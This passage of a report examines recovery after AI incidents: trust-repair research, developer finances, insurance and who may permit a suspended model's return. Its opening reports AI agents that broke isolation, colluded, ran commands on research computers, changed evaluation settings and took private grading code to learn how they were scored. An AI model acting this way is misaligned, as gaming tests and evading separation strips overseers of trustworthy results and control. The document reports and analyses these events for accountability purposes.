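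METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had been in contact with one another, and that about 700 took part in the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how OpenAI scored the evaluation, rather than to steal the answers.

Shutting down the first agent that staff caught would have left hundreds of others running, so containment had to cover the whole group. To repair the system, OpenAI needed to restore the separation between agents. It also needed to find out why the evaluation had given the agents a reason to look outside it, because moving the answers somewhere safer would not have removed their apparent motive.

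OpenAI's own systems were affected too. According to the company's account, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026), five agents used other agents' work on 19 July to run commands on its research computers, change evaluation settings and retrieve private grading code. OpenAI therefore could not simply trust the results of the affected evaluations. A developer in this position has to check its settings against a copy that the agents could not reach, and repeat the tests that matter for a release.

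OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". Its most visible change came in September, when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that tended to act without permission. That decision suggests more caution about such agents but does not prove that OpenAI had repaired the test environment. The US agencies did not recommend replaying the incident through the new controls until October, in Practice 7 of their voluntary guidance.

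California sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The allegation is unproven. The case may uncover records that a voluntary investigation could not obtain, but it may also make other developers more reluctant to invite investigators like METR, since a frank report can help a plaintiff.

### How long outside parties waited to hear

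Anthropic's customers learned of the suspension within hours, partly because they would have noticed it anyway. A company may not notice that an agent has broken into its systems, so it depends on the developer to tell it.

Google took four months to confirm the Gemini break-ins, according to the TechRadar piece. It may have warned the companies while it was still investigating, or only some time after it confirmed the break-ins. The four-month figure comes from a security vendor's co-founder, and it is weak evidence about delays unless the developers' own disclosures support it. A useful disclosure would give the dates when the agent acted, when staff first suspected it, and when they contacted the victim. The part the developer controls is the time between first suspicion and contact.

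A developer that waits for certainty before notifying a victim avoids raising a false alarm, but the victim may need to change passwords that same day. If confirmation takes four months, records of what the agent did may have expired by the time the victim is told. An early notice could state what the developer suspects, which accounts or systems to check, and when the next update will come. If the suspicion proves wrong, the recipient has lost a few hours.

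### Who could permit a return

| Case | Who held the authority | What they required |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, 26 June | The Commerce Secretary | Safeguards that the department considered appropriate, for listed organisations only |
| Fable 5, 30 June | The Commerce Secretary | Promises about security work, cooperation and reporting, after a new classifier and government tests |
| OpenAI's evaluations after the break-in | Apparently OpenAI itself | No binding standard |

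In Anthropic's case, the person who approved the return did not earn money from the model, and government researchers tested the repair. This arrangement resembles the independent board in the vaccine trials that O'Brien and colleagues described, except that a trial's board follows rules the company knows beforehand. Lutnick's department published no standard for the return, and Kessler told Congress that the order had not needed review by other agencies.

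OpenAI had the opposite arrangement. METR could examine the agents' behaviour and publish its findings, but it could not stop an evaluation from resuming. OpenAI itself judged whether it was ready to restart, even though it had the most to gain from doing so.

The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* proposes a division of labour that would address both problems. CAISI would evaluate a model, and the export control bureau could restrict it only based on CAISI's written finding. For a widely used product, the finding would have to show broad, continuing harm and reach congressional committees within 48 hours. The order would expire after 30 days unless new evidence justified renewing it, and the company could appeal.

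The time limit would not have shortened Anthropic's suspension, which ended after 18 days of controls. The written finding would have helped more, because the government at first gave Anthropic only verbal evidence, and the company had to infer that Amazon's report was the basis of the order. Engineers can fix a problem faster when they know exactly what officials have seen. Some evidence about cyberattacks would have to stay secret, but officials could show it to a few engineers with security clearance.

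Amazon shared a finding about a partner's model, and the government forced that model offline within a day. The proposal also recognises that companies that expect the same to happen to their own products may not report what they find. The Atlantic Council therefore recommends that the threshold for a review not depend on what developers volunteer, which would require CAISI to have enough staff to find serious faults on its own.

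## Experiments and surveys on restoring trust after an AI failure

A developer can fix a model and return it to service without regaining its users' trust. Psychologists have run experiments on how trust recovers, but most involve job applicants, forecasting formulas or robots, and most measure trust within a single session. These experiments are better evidence about which kinds of trust repair help than about how much they would help a chatbot's developer.

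### Competence, honesty and continued use

Trust in a model's competence means expecting its answers to be right. Trust in a company's honesty means expecting it to admit a fault and not knowingly put its own interests ahead of its users' safety. Continued use of a model may not reflect either kind of trust. For example, a programmer may think a model writes excellent code, doubt that the developer would admit to a decline in quality, and keep using it because an employer pays for it.

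People's reported trust can also differ from their behaviour. In an experiment described in *The Effect of Voice and Repair Strategy on Trust Formation and Repair* (2025), people playing a game relied more on a robot with a modern synthetic voice than on one with the default voice, but indicated the opposite in questionnaires. A developer that surveys its users after an incident therefore can't assume their answers predict their behaviour.

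### Apology, denial and the cause of a failure

Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004), in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, asked 200 students to play a manager hiring a senior tax accountant. The students watched a videotaped interview in which the recruiter mentioned that the applicant had been accused, at her last job, of filing a tax return that understated a client's income. Some students heard that she hadn't known the tax rules well enough (a failure of competence), and others heard that she had done it on purpose (a failure of integrity). She then responded either by taking responsibility, apologising and saying it would not happen again, or by denying the accusation and blaming office politics.

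An apology generally worked better when the accusation concerned competence, and a denial worked better when it concerned integrity. The effect was strongest on ratings of the job candidate's integrity (a standardised coefficient of 0.44) and weaker on willingness to hire her (0.20) and to give her responsibility (0.14). Two other measures, including her perceived competence, showed no clear effect. Kim and colleagues attribute the pattern to how people interpret a single event. A good accountant can make a mistake, so one error is weak evidence of incompetence, and a promise to do better is believable. But people assume that only a dishonest accountant cheats, so admitting to cheating is hard to recover from.

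In a second experiment, 444 students also read an official ruling that the applicant was guilty or innocent. The pattern held on four of five measures. Surprisingly, when the ruling found that she had cheated, students who had heard her deny it rated her about as well on most measures as those who had heard her apologise. Neither response seems to have restored trust fully, since ratings generally stayed below those that a separate group of 71 students gave before hearing the accusation. The students rated her straight after the video, so the experiments didn't measure how long the repair lasted.

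The tax return was equally wrong in every version, and only the explanation differed. Many AI failures can also be explained in more than one way. For example, OpenAI could attribute the flattery in its GPT-4o update to a reward signal with an unexpected effect or to its decision to launch despite testers' doubts, and it acknowledged both.

*Trust violations due to error or choice* (2025) compared two explanations from human and robotic partners that had led participants into a hazard. The partner said either that it had failed to detect the threat or that it had chosen the fastest route despite the risk. The first explanation repaired every aspect of trustworthiness that the researchers measured. The second repaired only perceptions of the partner's ability, not of its integrity or goodwill. The results were the same for human and robotic partners.

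A developer has a reason to call a bad decision a bug, and users may not be able to tell the difference. For *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), Jones, Wong and colleagues instructed a language model to argue for wrong answers. Students who interacted with it noticed that it was often wrong, but rated honest error and deliberate deception as almost equally likely explanations (5.7 and 5.9 on a seven-point scale). A postmortem that covers who approved the release and what they knew at the time makes it harder to pass off a bad decision as a bug.

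Fuoli's *Denial outperforms apology* notes that crisis communication research has generally favoured apology. Experiments on trust between individuals, however, favour denial after an integrity failure. Denial depends on people being unsure what happened, but AI incidents leave logs, screenshots and employees who may talk to journalists. A false denial would also leave users relying on a faulty product, which is a good reason not to issue one even if it would restore trust.

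Refusing to confirm or deny an accusation is also a suboptimal response to both kinds of failure, according to two laboratory studies with participants from two countries in *Silence Speaks Volumes* (Ferrin, Kim and colleagues, 2007). Like an apology, it doesn't dispel suspicion of guilt, and like a denial, it gives no sign of future improvement. A developer that doesn't yet know the cause could still confirm the fault, describe the interim fix and say when it will publish more.

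### Why people abandon some machines and keep following others

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies with about 2,400 people in total. Participants predicted how well business students had done or how US states ranked by departing airline passengers. A statistical model forecast both more accurately than people did, and in the airline task people's errors were almost twice as large as the model's. Some participants watched the model make 10 or 15 predictions and saw the true result each time before choosing whose forecasts would determine their bonus.

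Watching the model make forecasts made people less likely to bet on it, even though it was more accurate than the humans. In the first study, average confidence in the model was 2.49 on a five-point scale among people who had watched only its forecasts, and 3.04 among those who had seen no forecasts. Watching humans make larger errors did not consistently lower confidence in them. People who had watched the model were about as confident in its forecasts as in the human ones, yet most bet on the human.

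Dietvorst and colleagues did not test any repair, and participants made their choice in the same session. The study also concerned ordinary forecasting errors rather than a sudden fault. Still, a developer could lose users by returning a model to service that makes visible mistakes, even if it is better than the alternatives.

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found the opposite, that people preferred an algorithm's advice to a person's. The two findings are compatible if people start out trusting algorithms and lose that trust when they see errors.

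The experiments by Jones and colleagues fit this explanation and add a condition. Students answered questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, then discussed five of them with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which argued for answers the researchers had chosen. In the largest experiment, with 420 students after exclusions, the model argued for the right answer in either all or none of a student's first four rounds. In the fifth, it argued against a correct answer that the student was very confident about. The table shows how often it succeeded in a full conversation.

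| Feedback after each round | Persuaded after four right answers | Persuaded after four wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Students learned the correct answer | 67% | 21% |
| Students did not | 38% | 48% |

The difference in the second row could easily be chance, so without feedback, the model's record had no detectable effect on whether students followed it. In an earlier experiment without feedback, students rated a consistently wrong assistant as wrong more often than a consistently right one. But the wrong assistant still persuaded 89% of students in the last round, compared with 90% for the accurate one. Students were unsure about the question in that round, which made them easier to persuade.

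Trust started high in these experiments and fell only when students learned that the advice was wrong. This helps reconcile the results with those of Dietvorst and colleagues, whose participants also saw the true result after every forecast. People may abandon a forecasting tool after seeing it make errors, but keep following a chatbot if they can't see that its advice is wrong.

A lack of complaints after a model returns is therefore weak evidence that the repair worked. A developer also can't rely on users to lower their trust during an incident, so it would have to tell them which answers were likely to be wrong.

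### Repairs tried on robots and chatbots

Most experiments on repairing trust in machines have used robots. In 2022, Esterwood and Robert reviewed 22 studies in *A Literature Review of Trust Repair in HRI* (human-robot interaction) and found mixed results. Apologies repaired trust in three studies, failed to in two and damaged it in one. Explanations repaired trust in one study and failed to in five. Apologies seemed to work better soon after the failure, and explanations worked less well when the failure was severe.

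The same researchers later combined 22 studies, covering 3,763 people, that compared trying to repair trust with not trying. Hindi (2025), in *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust*, reports that apologies and explanations did best, but that Esterwood described the overall effect as "so small that it's not practically meaningful." This is stronger evidence than the earlier count of successes and failures because every study had a comparison group. The result suggests that a developer shouldn't expect a well-written apology to win back many users by itself.

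Trust is harder to restore after repeated failures. Esterwood and Robert had 240 people work with a robot that made three mistakes and responded with apologies, denials, explanations or promises. None of these fully restored trust after the third mistake, according to Safety+Health's *'Three strikes'*. The number three probably depends on the task, since a regular chatbot user may see three small errors in a morning. But the result suggests that a developer whose fixes keep failing may be unable to fully restore trust through such responses.

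*WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) cites research in which a robot's broken promise reduced trust more sharply than a failure after a simpler attempt to repair trust. Anthropic risked a similar loss of trust when it announced too early that it had resolved its routing fault. Promising something the company controls, such as the date of the next update, would be safer than promising that a fault will never return.

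Some individual results are more encouraging. In *When Robots Say No* (2025), 38 people worked with a robot that refused to help them immediately, with or without an explanation. Trust scores later in the session recovered to 7.89 with the explanation and 6.21 without it. The difference is large, but the sample was small, and the experiment covered only one session and tested a refusal rather than a malfunction.

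*A robot should compensate for its mistakes* (2025) reports an online experiment in which a robot repeatedly let its partner down during a shared task. Compensation worked best, raising trust and willingness to work together again and reducing discomfort. However, an earlier study found that apologies with an acknowledgement and an explanation built more trust than compensation alone, although compensation gave people more immediate satisfaction. A developer can offer both an apology and compensation. OpenAI's usage resets went to people who stayed, whereas Anthropic's Fable 5 refunds could do little to keep customers because they had to cancel to get one.

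That earlier finding comes from a review of past work in *Who's Sorry Now* (Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues, 2025). *Who's Sorry Now* also tested apologies from chatbots by showing 162 people invented conversations in which a chatbot made a mistake, apologised and corrected it. Participants chose between three kinds of apology, two at a time: a bare "I'm sorry", one that explained the cause, and one that acknowledged the effect on the user.

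Overall, participants preferred the explanation. But for a biased career suggestion, they preferred the apology that acknowledged the harm, and some rejected the explanation because it seemed to blame the training data. For an invented citation, they didn't clearly prefer any apology. They also expected to trust a chatbot more after a simple factual error than after a biased answer or an invented source.

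These results measure preferences between messages, not trust. The chatbot fixed its mistake in every conversation, and the researchers excluded flattery because they wanted errors that users could plausibly notice. The study therefore can't show what OpenAI should have written after the GPT-4o update.

A chatbot's apology also differs from its developer's because a developer can change its release process after apologising, while a chatbot can produce a fluent apology without changing anything. About 31% of participants attributed control over a chatbot's behaviour to the people behind it. *From Apology to Action* (2026), a study of AI agents playing strategic games, concludes that an agent's apology is limited evidence about whether it will cooperate afterwards. If a coding agent deletes a file and apologises, its user would learn more from a new permission limit than from the apology.

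### Use after a failure

People's accounts of ordinary use show that errors do not always reduce trust. In a survey reported in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 49% of participants said that hallucinations had not changed their trust in language models, 20% reported a minor loss and 31% a significant one. Some had become more suspicious but used the models as much as before. Many decided case by case, trusting a chatbot with trivial questions but not with important ones.

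Some of the people whose trust had not changed may have expected errors from the start and checked the answers. Others may never have noticed a serious error. A few participants seem to have lost trust during the survey, when they saw an example of a hallucination. They had used chatbots steadily until then because they did not know about the fault, not because they had forgiven it.

About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week when OpenAI released the flattering update in April 2025. Later that year the figure was more than 700 million, according to research by Chatterji and colleagues that Jones and colleagues cite. The failure did not stop the product from growing, but the totals don't show how many users forgave OpenAI, how many never heard about the update, and how many were new users who replaced those who left.

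Users may also stay with a chatbot because it holds months of their stored memories and saved projects, or because their employer allows only that one. Some may even value the behaviour the developer is trying to remove, as the protests over GPT-4o's replacement suggest. Conversely, customers may leave over price or for a better model while still trusting the old one.

A developer could learn more by comparing users who encountered a fault with similar users who did not. Anthropic's routing fault is an unusually good opportunity for this because it affected only some Claude Code users. Anthropic could compare the two groups' cancellations, the kinds of task they attempted and how often they checked the output in the three months after the fault. It would have to match the groups by how much they used the tool, since heavy users were more likely to encounter the fault.

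Polls could help measure trust in a company's honesty, which usage data barely capture. To measure whether that trust recovers, pollsters would need to ask the same users the same question about a named company before the failure, after it and again some months later. A single national poll on AI companies would be hard to interpret, because people's answers may also reflect worries about jobs, electricity bills or AI in general.

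### From a short task to months of use

In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, students had five conversations, which lasted 1.2 minutes on average. Someone who has used a chatbot every day for a year has far more experience to weigh against one failure, and may have habits or an emotional attachment that no short experiment can create. Losing a bonus of a few dollars is also much less serious than receiving harmful medical advice or having a database deleted.

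Longer relationships might reverse some results. Kim and colleagues chose to study people with little or no shared history. They cite research by Bottom and colleagues, in which admitting fault could restore cooperation better than denial after short interactions but worse after longer ones. Kim and colleagues saw no reason to expect their own findings to fail in longer relationships, but they did not test this.

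The laboratory evidence is most useful for showing the direction of an effect. Chatbot users, like the participants in these experiments, plausibly forgive an error more easily than a deliberate choice and lose patience with repeated failures. The size and duration of an effect are much less likely to carry over. To measure those, researchers would need to follow regular users for weeks after a real or simulated fault.

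### Which repairs have support

Giving users some control may restore trust more than sending them another message. Three studies in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) found that people will use an imperfect forecasting algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. A chatbot's developer might let users choose a model version, turn stored memory on or off, or approve an agent's actions in advance. These options only loosely resemble adjusting a forecast, and a setting that users don't understand would give them little control.

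| Repair | Support | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apology | Helps after failures of competence; small average effect with robots | Weak after a failure of integrity or repeated failures |
| Explanation | Small average effect with robots; people prefer it from chatbots | Can sound like an excuse, and may call a decision a bug |
| Compensation | The most effective repair in one robot experiment | Evidence conflicts on whether it works alone |
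| User control | Increased use of forecasting algorithms | Chatbots differ, and use is not the same as trust |
| Independent review | Indirect: an official ruling changed trust in a job applicant | The ruling concerned guilt, not whether a repair worked |

The case for independent review rests mostly on reasoning. In the second experiment by Kim and colleagues, a ruling of innocence after an independent audit raised all five measures of trust. This suggests that people pay attention to an outside finding, but readers of a review of a repaired model would also need to know who paid the reviewers, what they could examine and whether they tested the original fault.

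Another advantage of review is that it can lower trust when the repair has failed. A good apology or generous compensation could raise trust even if the model is no safer.

### Restored trust and warranted trust

Trust is restored when people rely on a model or company about as much as they did before the failure, and it is warranted when the model or company is as reliable as they believe. A developer can achieve either without the other. In *Robot*, a University of Michigan press release on the three-mistake study, Esterwood warns that a robot that has learned from its mistakes may never get the chance to show it. That would leave trust too low. For chatbots, experiments by Jones and colleagues suggest that trust staying too high is the more serious danger, at least where users can't check the answers.

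Users usually can't tell from their own experience whether a rare fault is gone. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a fault affects one conversation in 10,000. Someone who has ten conversations a day would encounter it about once every 1,000 days, or 2.7 years. Months of good answers would restore this person's trust even if the developer had fixed nothing.

Restored trust would be unwarranted if the developer fixed only the example that became public, called a deliberate trade-off an accident, or returned the model to service before finding the cause. Returning trust to its level before the failure may also be the wrong goal. Many GPT-4o users presumably trusted its praise too much even before the April update, so a good recovery would have left them more sceptical than they were before it.

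A developer could give people better grounds for trust by publishing how often the original fault occurred before and after the repair, how many tests it ran, and who checked the result. It could also send affected users examples of the wrong answers, which would give them the feedback that most participants needed before they adjusted. Some of these users would then trust the model less, and the developer might lose revenue.

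## Financial evidence on who pays for recovery

Developers need money for refunds, outside tests and fallback models soon after a model goes offline. Public records contain much more information about developers' funds than about their spending on recovery. The most useful record is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the public in the United States. Anthropic published it on 26 October 2026 and went public in November.

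A company preparing to sell shares has a legal incentive to list every risk it can think of, so a warning in its filing is weak evidence that the event is likely. Nearly a third of Anthropic's 335-page filing is about risks, and CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* cites Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, as saying that long lists are common. The filing's figures for revenue, cash and commitments are more reliable, because investors can sue a company that misstates them.

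### What a withdrawal costs

| Cost | When it arises | What makes it larger |
|---|---|---|
| Lost sales | While the model is offline, and later if customers leave | A weak fallback model |
| Refunds and service credits | Within weeks | Many customers who bought a plan for one model |
| Spare computing capacity | Every month, even without an incident | Keeping a full set of chips loaded with the old version |
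| Repair and retesting | Before the model returns | A repair that needs new training |
| Investigation | From the first hours, sometimes for years | Demands from regulators |
| Legal claims and fines | Often years later | One fault that harms many people |

Anthropic's suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is the best case for estimating lost sales, but Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) gives no figure for them. It reports that Anthropic warns in its prospectus that similar government actions could happen again and damage its reputation. Anthropic also warns of possible "material revenue losses", but in connection with an earlier dispute, in which the president ordered federal agencies to stop using its models and the Defense Department designated the company a supply-chain risk.

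Figures in IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic's Priciest AI Model Struggles for Adoption as Cheaper Rivals Gain Ground*, which cites the Financial Times, allow a rough estimate of Anthropic's lost revenue. Anthropic's annualized revenue was $47 billion in May 2026, or about $129 million a day. By August, Fable 5 accounted for about 11% of what businesses spent on Anthropic's tools, according to payment data from 70,000 companies. If that share had applied to all revenue in June, Fable 5 would have earned about $14 million a day, or $270 million over 19 days. If older Claude models had kept 70% of those sales, Anthropic would have lost about $80 million, or 0.7% of its revenue for the quarter.

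The real loss was probably smaller than the estimate because Fable 5 was only three days old and still included in paid plans. But the estimate leaves out losses from Mythos 5 and from any customers who later chose another developer because they feared a second suspension.

Such lasting effects are hard to separate from other changes. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that revenue rose from $11.56 billion in the second quarter to $16.96 billion in the third, so the company grew despite the suspension. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, considers that growth disappointing and mentions several possible reasons, including Fable's data retention. That retention is partly a safety measure, so safeguards may keep reducing sales after a model has returned.

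### A worked example

Suppose a model earns $10 million a day and its developer suspends it for 19 days. A fallback model keeps 70% of the sales, so the developer loses $3 million a day, or $57 million in total. The developer also pays $10 million in refunds and $5 million for repairs, which brings the cost to $72 million. If the chance of such a suspension is 20% a year, the expected cost is $14.4 million a year.

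The result depends heavily on the fallback model. In the table, refunds and repairs stay the same, and only the share of sales that the fallback preserves varies.

| Sales kept by the fallback | Lost sales | Total cost of the event | Expected cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $190 million | $205 million | $41 million |
| 70% | $57 million | $72 million | $14.4 million |
| 90% | $19 million | $34 million | $6.8 million |

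Improving the fallback from 70% to 90% saves $38 million per event, or $7.6 million in an average year. The developer could spend up to that amount each year on spare chips and testing for the better fallback and at least break even on average, even though the spending saves nothing in years without an incident.

Expected cost is a poor guide to how much money the developer needs to have available. If it saved $14.4 million at the start of each year, it would not have $72 million until the start of the fifth year, and the chance of at least one suspension before then is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. Until the fund is full, the developer needs another source for the rest, such as general cash, a loan or an insurer.

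### Revenue and cash

When sales stop, most of a developer's costs continue. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic's revenue depends largely on how much customers use its models, while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed. The company has agreed to spend $111 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon Web Services and $31 billion with Microsoft "regardless of actual usage", as quoted by thezvi. A dollar of lost sales therefore costs Anthropic nearly a dollar of cash. Because these costs are fixed, a developer that suspends a model can run the fallback on the same chips at little extra expense.

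Operating profit is an unreliable source of money for recovery. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026, enough to pay for the $72 million event 13 times over. In the third quarter it made an operating loss of $567 million, so it would have had to pay for the event from its savings.

At the end of June, Anthropic's savings included $112.4 billion in cash and cash equivalents and $19.3 billion in short-term investments. If all its models had been offline for 19 days with no fallback, the company would have lost about $3.5 billion in sales at the third quarter's rate, or less than 3% of that money. Anthropic could afford refunds, retesting and a few weeks without its best model.

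If a withdrawal lasted long enough to slow Anthropic's growth, refunds would be a minor part of the problem, because the company has already promised so much money to its suppliers. Its purchase commitments and leases totaled about $895.4 billion at the end of September, according to Financial Express, or 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that growth below expectations could strain its liquidity and increase the risk of default under its financing agreements.

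A company may also have enough cash to pay for recovery without having reserved any for it. A manager who needs $20 million to compensate users then has to justify the spending against every other use of the company's money. The company's accounts are unlikely to show whether it has set money aside, because US accounting rules generally allow it to record a provision only for a loss that is already probable and that it can estimate. A budget for an incident that may never happen would normally be an internal document.

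### Insurance

Reported insurance limits are small compared with the largest claims. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*, citing the Financial Times in October 2025, reports that OpenAI had secured about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. That is about four times the cost of the $72 million event, but the policy may not cover lost sales and repairs. Liability insurance usually pays other people's claims against the company, so a developer would need separate cover for its own losses.

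*Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case and that its insurance did not fully cover the sum. The settlement is several times OpenAI's reported limit. The case concerned copyright rather than a failed model, so it doesn't establish how insurers would treat an AI incident, but it shows that a developer can owe more than its insurers will pay. Sellers also reports that insurance for Anthropic's directors and officers is becoming more expensive.

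Anthropic expects that losses from a catastrophe could exceed what the whole insurance market can cover. In its IPO filing, quoted in National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*, the company calls the market for AI-specific insurance "nascent and evolving" and warns of "potentially significant uninsured losses". Insurers prefer to cover many independent risks, such as house fires in different towns, but a faulty model can harm thousands of customers on the same day, so their claims arrive together.

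Insurers have also begun to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. According to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*, a review of state filings found that by mid-2026 insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions in 49 states for commercial general liability policies, which cover injuries and property damage that a business causes to others. The number overstates the change so far, because insurers do not have to put a filed exclusion in every policy, and Bloomberg Law describes their use as limited. The count may also include the same wording once for each state.

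How much coverage an exclusion removes depends on its wording. Some exclude claims "for" a particular kind of loss, while others exclude any claim "arising out of" AI-generated output. Suppose an AI agent gives a warehouse worker a wrong instruction and the worker is injured. The claim is for an injury, but it arises out of the agent's output, so the broader wording could leave the warehouse uninsured. The warehouse might then seek the money from the developer. Older exclusions for cyber incidents or professional services can have the same effect without mentioning AI, and according to Bloomberg Law they are the greater worry for now.

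New AI-specific policies may fill some of these gaps, but their terms can be poorly suited to recovery. Some cover only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose. A business that switches to a fallback model during an incident could lose its cover unless the policy also lists the fallback, and a repaired version might need a new declaration. Other policies exclude "black-box" systems that the insured business cannot explain, which could describe almost any large language model.

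National Law Review expects AI insurance to develop as cyber insurance did. Traditional policies at first covered cyber losses without mentioning them, then insurers added exclusions, and a separate market formed to sell the missing coverage. The forecast is plausible, but a company whose model fails in 2026 has to rely on the policies available now.

### Contract terms

A contract can shift the cost of an incident to the party that negotiates less well. Bloomberg Law advises businesses to use indemnities (promises to cover another party's losses), limits on liability, and requirements that an AI supplier carry insurance. Developers can also use indemnities and liability limits to shift costs to their customers.

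Suppose a contract limits the developer's liability to the fees a customer paid in the past year. A retailer that pays $100,000 a year and loses $2 million in sales during a suspension would bear at least $1.9 million of that loss. If the contract also excuses suspensions ordered by a government, the retailer would bear the full $2 million. The exceptions that O'Brien and colleagues recommended could leave a customer with losses of this size.

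Even with a strict limit on what each customer can claim, a developer's total liability can be large. IBTimes Australia reports that about 6,000 customers each spend at least $100,000 a year on Anthropic's products. If all of them had the contract in this example and could claim the full amount after one incident, Anthropic would owe at least $600 million, twice OpenAI's reported insurance limit.

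Sellers reports that Anthropic's prospectus discloses uncapped indemnities, which commit the company to covering other parties' losses however large they become. In its summary of risks, quoted in IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, Anthropic warns that "our contractual protections and insurance may be insufficient".

Contracts also leave out many of the people a model affects. Anthropic's *U.S. K-12 Terms of Service* are an agreement with the school, the district or the teacher. A pupil who received harmful advice through a school's product would probably have no claim under that contract and would have to rely on general law, like the victims of the break-ins by AI agents. Lawsuits such as California's case against OpenAI may cover some of these losses, but only after victims have spent years paying for their own recovery.

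### Investors

When insurance and contracts don't fully cover a loss, a developer that has not yet made much profit pays with its investors' money. The Decoder reports that OpenAI was considering a form of self-insurance funded from roughly $60 billion of investor money, and that Anthropic was using its own funds to help pay its copyright settlement. By June 2026 Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion and still had most of it, so investors' money was already its main protection against a large loss.

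Investors knew about the risk of a forced withdrawal. Four days after the June suspension, *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) described the government's power to shut Anthropic down as a difficulty for the planned share sale. Demand was still strong, and Bloomberg Law cites reports of orders for about six times the number of shares available. Investors may have judged a forced withdrawal affordable or unlikely, or they may have cared more about growth.

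Investors give a developer flexible money without an insurer's conditions. But they also have a reason to dislike withdrawing a model, because they see the lost sales at once, while harm to users may take years to cost the company money. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports that the prospectus warns investors about the same trade-off before a launch, when delaying or restricting a model for more tests could hurt Anthropic's competitive position and customer relationships.

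Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors have to balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct materially affects. They could cite this duty to justify compensating users beyond what a contract requires. But the duty does not set an amount, so it does not replace a recovery budget.

### Where experts would put the next effort

Incident response did well in *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), for which specialists from industry, government and civil society compared possible projects in AI security. After interviews with senior experts, 14 people at a workshop scored each project's importance, and seven others assessed its difficulty. The researchers then calculated each project's cost-effectiveness from its importance, the effort it needed and how much others were already doing.

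The experts ranked incident response frameworks and playbooks third for cost-effectiveness but outside the top ten for importance. They apparently considered this work fairly easy or neglected, but not more valuable than options such as a national strategy to deter the theft of AI models, which they ranked first for importance.

Gekker and colleagues define cost as effort in general, including the difficulty of coordinating many organisations, so a developer can't use their ranking to decide how many dollars to spend. So few people scored the items that a difference of one or two places probably means little. Several authors work for companies that could profit from the recommendations, but their disclosure statement connects those interests mainly to other projects, such as attack testing, auditing and the oversight of agents.

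The suggested measures for incident response are exercises, specialised tools and standard playbooks, which could include rolling back to a safe checkpoint. These would all help a developer restore a model sooner, but none would provide money for refunds or damages.

### Compulsory insurance and common funds

Some researchers propose making developers pay in advance for the worst incidents. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, models such a scheme on the nuclear power industry. A developer would be liable for catastrophes its AI caused, even without proof of negligence, and no other company would share the liability. In exchange, the law would limit the developer's liability, which the developer would have to insure. The scheme would also cover events that could easily have become catastrophes, so insurers would have a reason to examine near misses.

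The US Price-Anderson Act of 1957 is the main precedent. According to *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), it caps liability for a nuclear accident at the maximum insurance available to the industry. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes nuclear schemes as layered, with compulsory cover and common funds or pools of insurers, because private insurers can absorb only limited losses.

Copying the cap could work badly while AI insurance remains scarce. If legislators had set it at the $300 million that OpenAI reportedly obtained, victims or taxpayers would have had to bear $4.7 billion of the harm from a $5 billion incident. A common fund could raise the limit. If ten developers each had to contribute up to $500 million after an accident, the fund would add up to $5 billion without anyone having to hold all that cash beforehand. Careful developers would object to paying for a careless rival,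 but the prospect of paying would also give them a reason to demand better safety from it.

Insurance can make accidents more likely if the insured company takes less care, a problem called moral hazard. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) weighs this against insurers' efforts to prevent losses. Insurers can inspect the companies they cover, require safety measures, charge more for higher risks, and leave companies to pay part of each loss. Insurance reduces harm overall only if these efforts outweigh the moral hazard. Critics cited in the article point out that insurers have sometimes failed at this, for example by underpricing risks to win customers or encouraging box-ticking.

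Trout expects compulsory insurance to help most with catastrophes that harm people other than a company's customers. A developer may take too little care to prevent these because a large enough disaster would bankrupt it before it had paid everyone, and its customers may not punish it for risks to strangers. Customers do punish ordinary product failures, so insurance adds less in those cases. By this reasoning, the case for compulsory insurance is much weaker for a flattering chatbot or a 19-day suspension than for an agent that shuts down a power grid.

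Trout therefore proposes a narrow requirement that a few major developers insure catastrophic risks through a specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which its policyholders own. Trout would bar pure captives, which are insurers owned by the only company they cover. A captive pays with its owner's money, so it spreads no risk and gives no outsider a financial reason to inspect the developer. OpenAI's idea of insuring itself with investor funds would have the same weakness. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an interest in more AI insurance, but states that the company did not fund the research.

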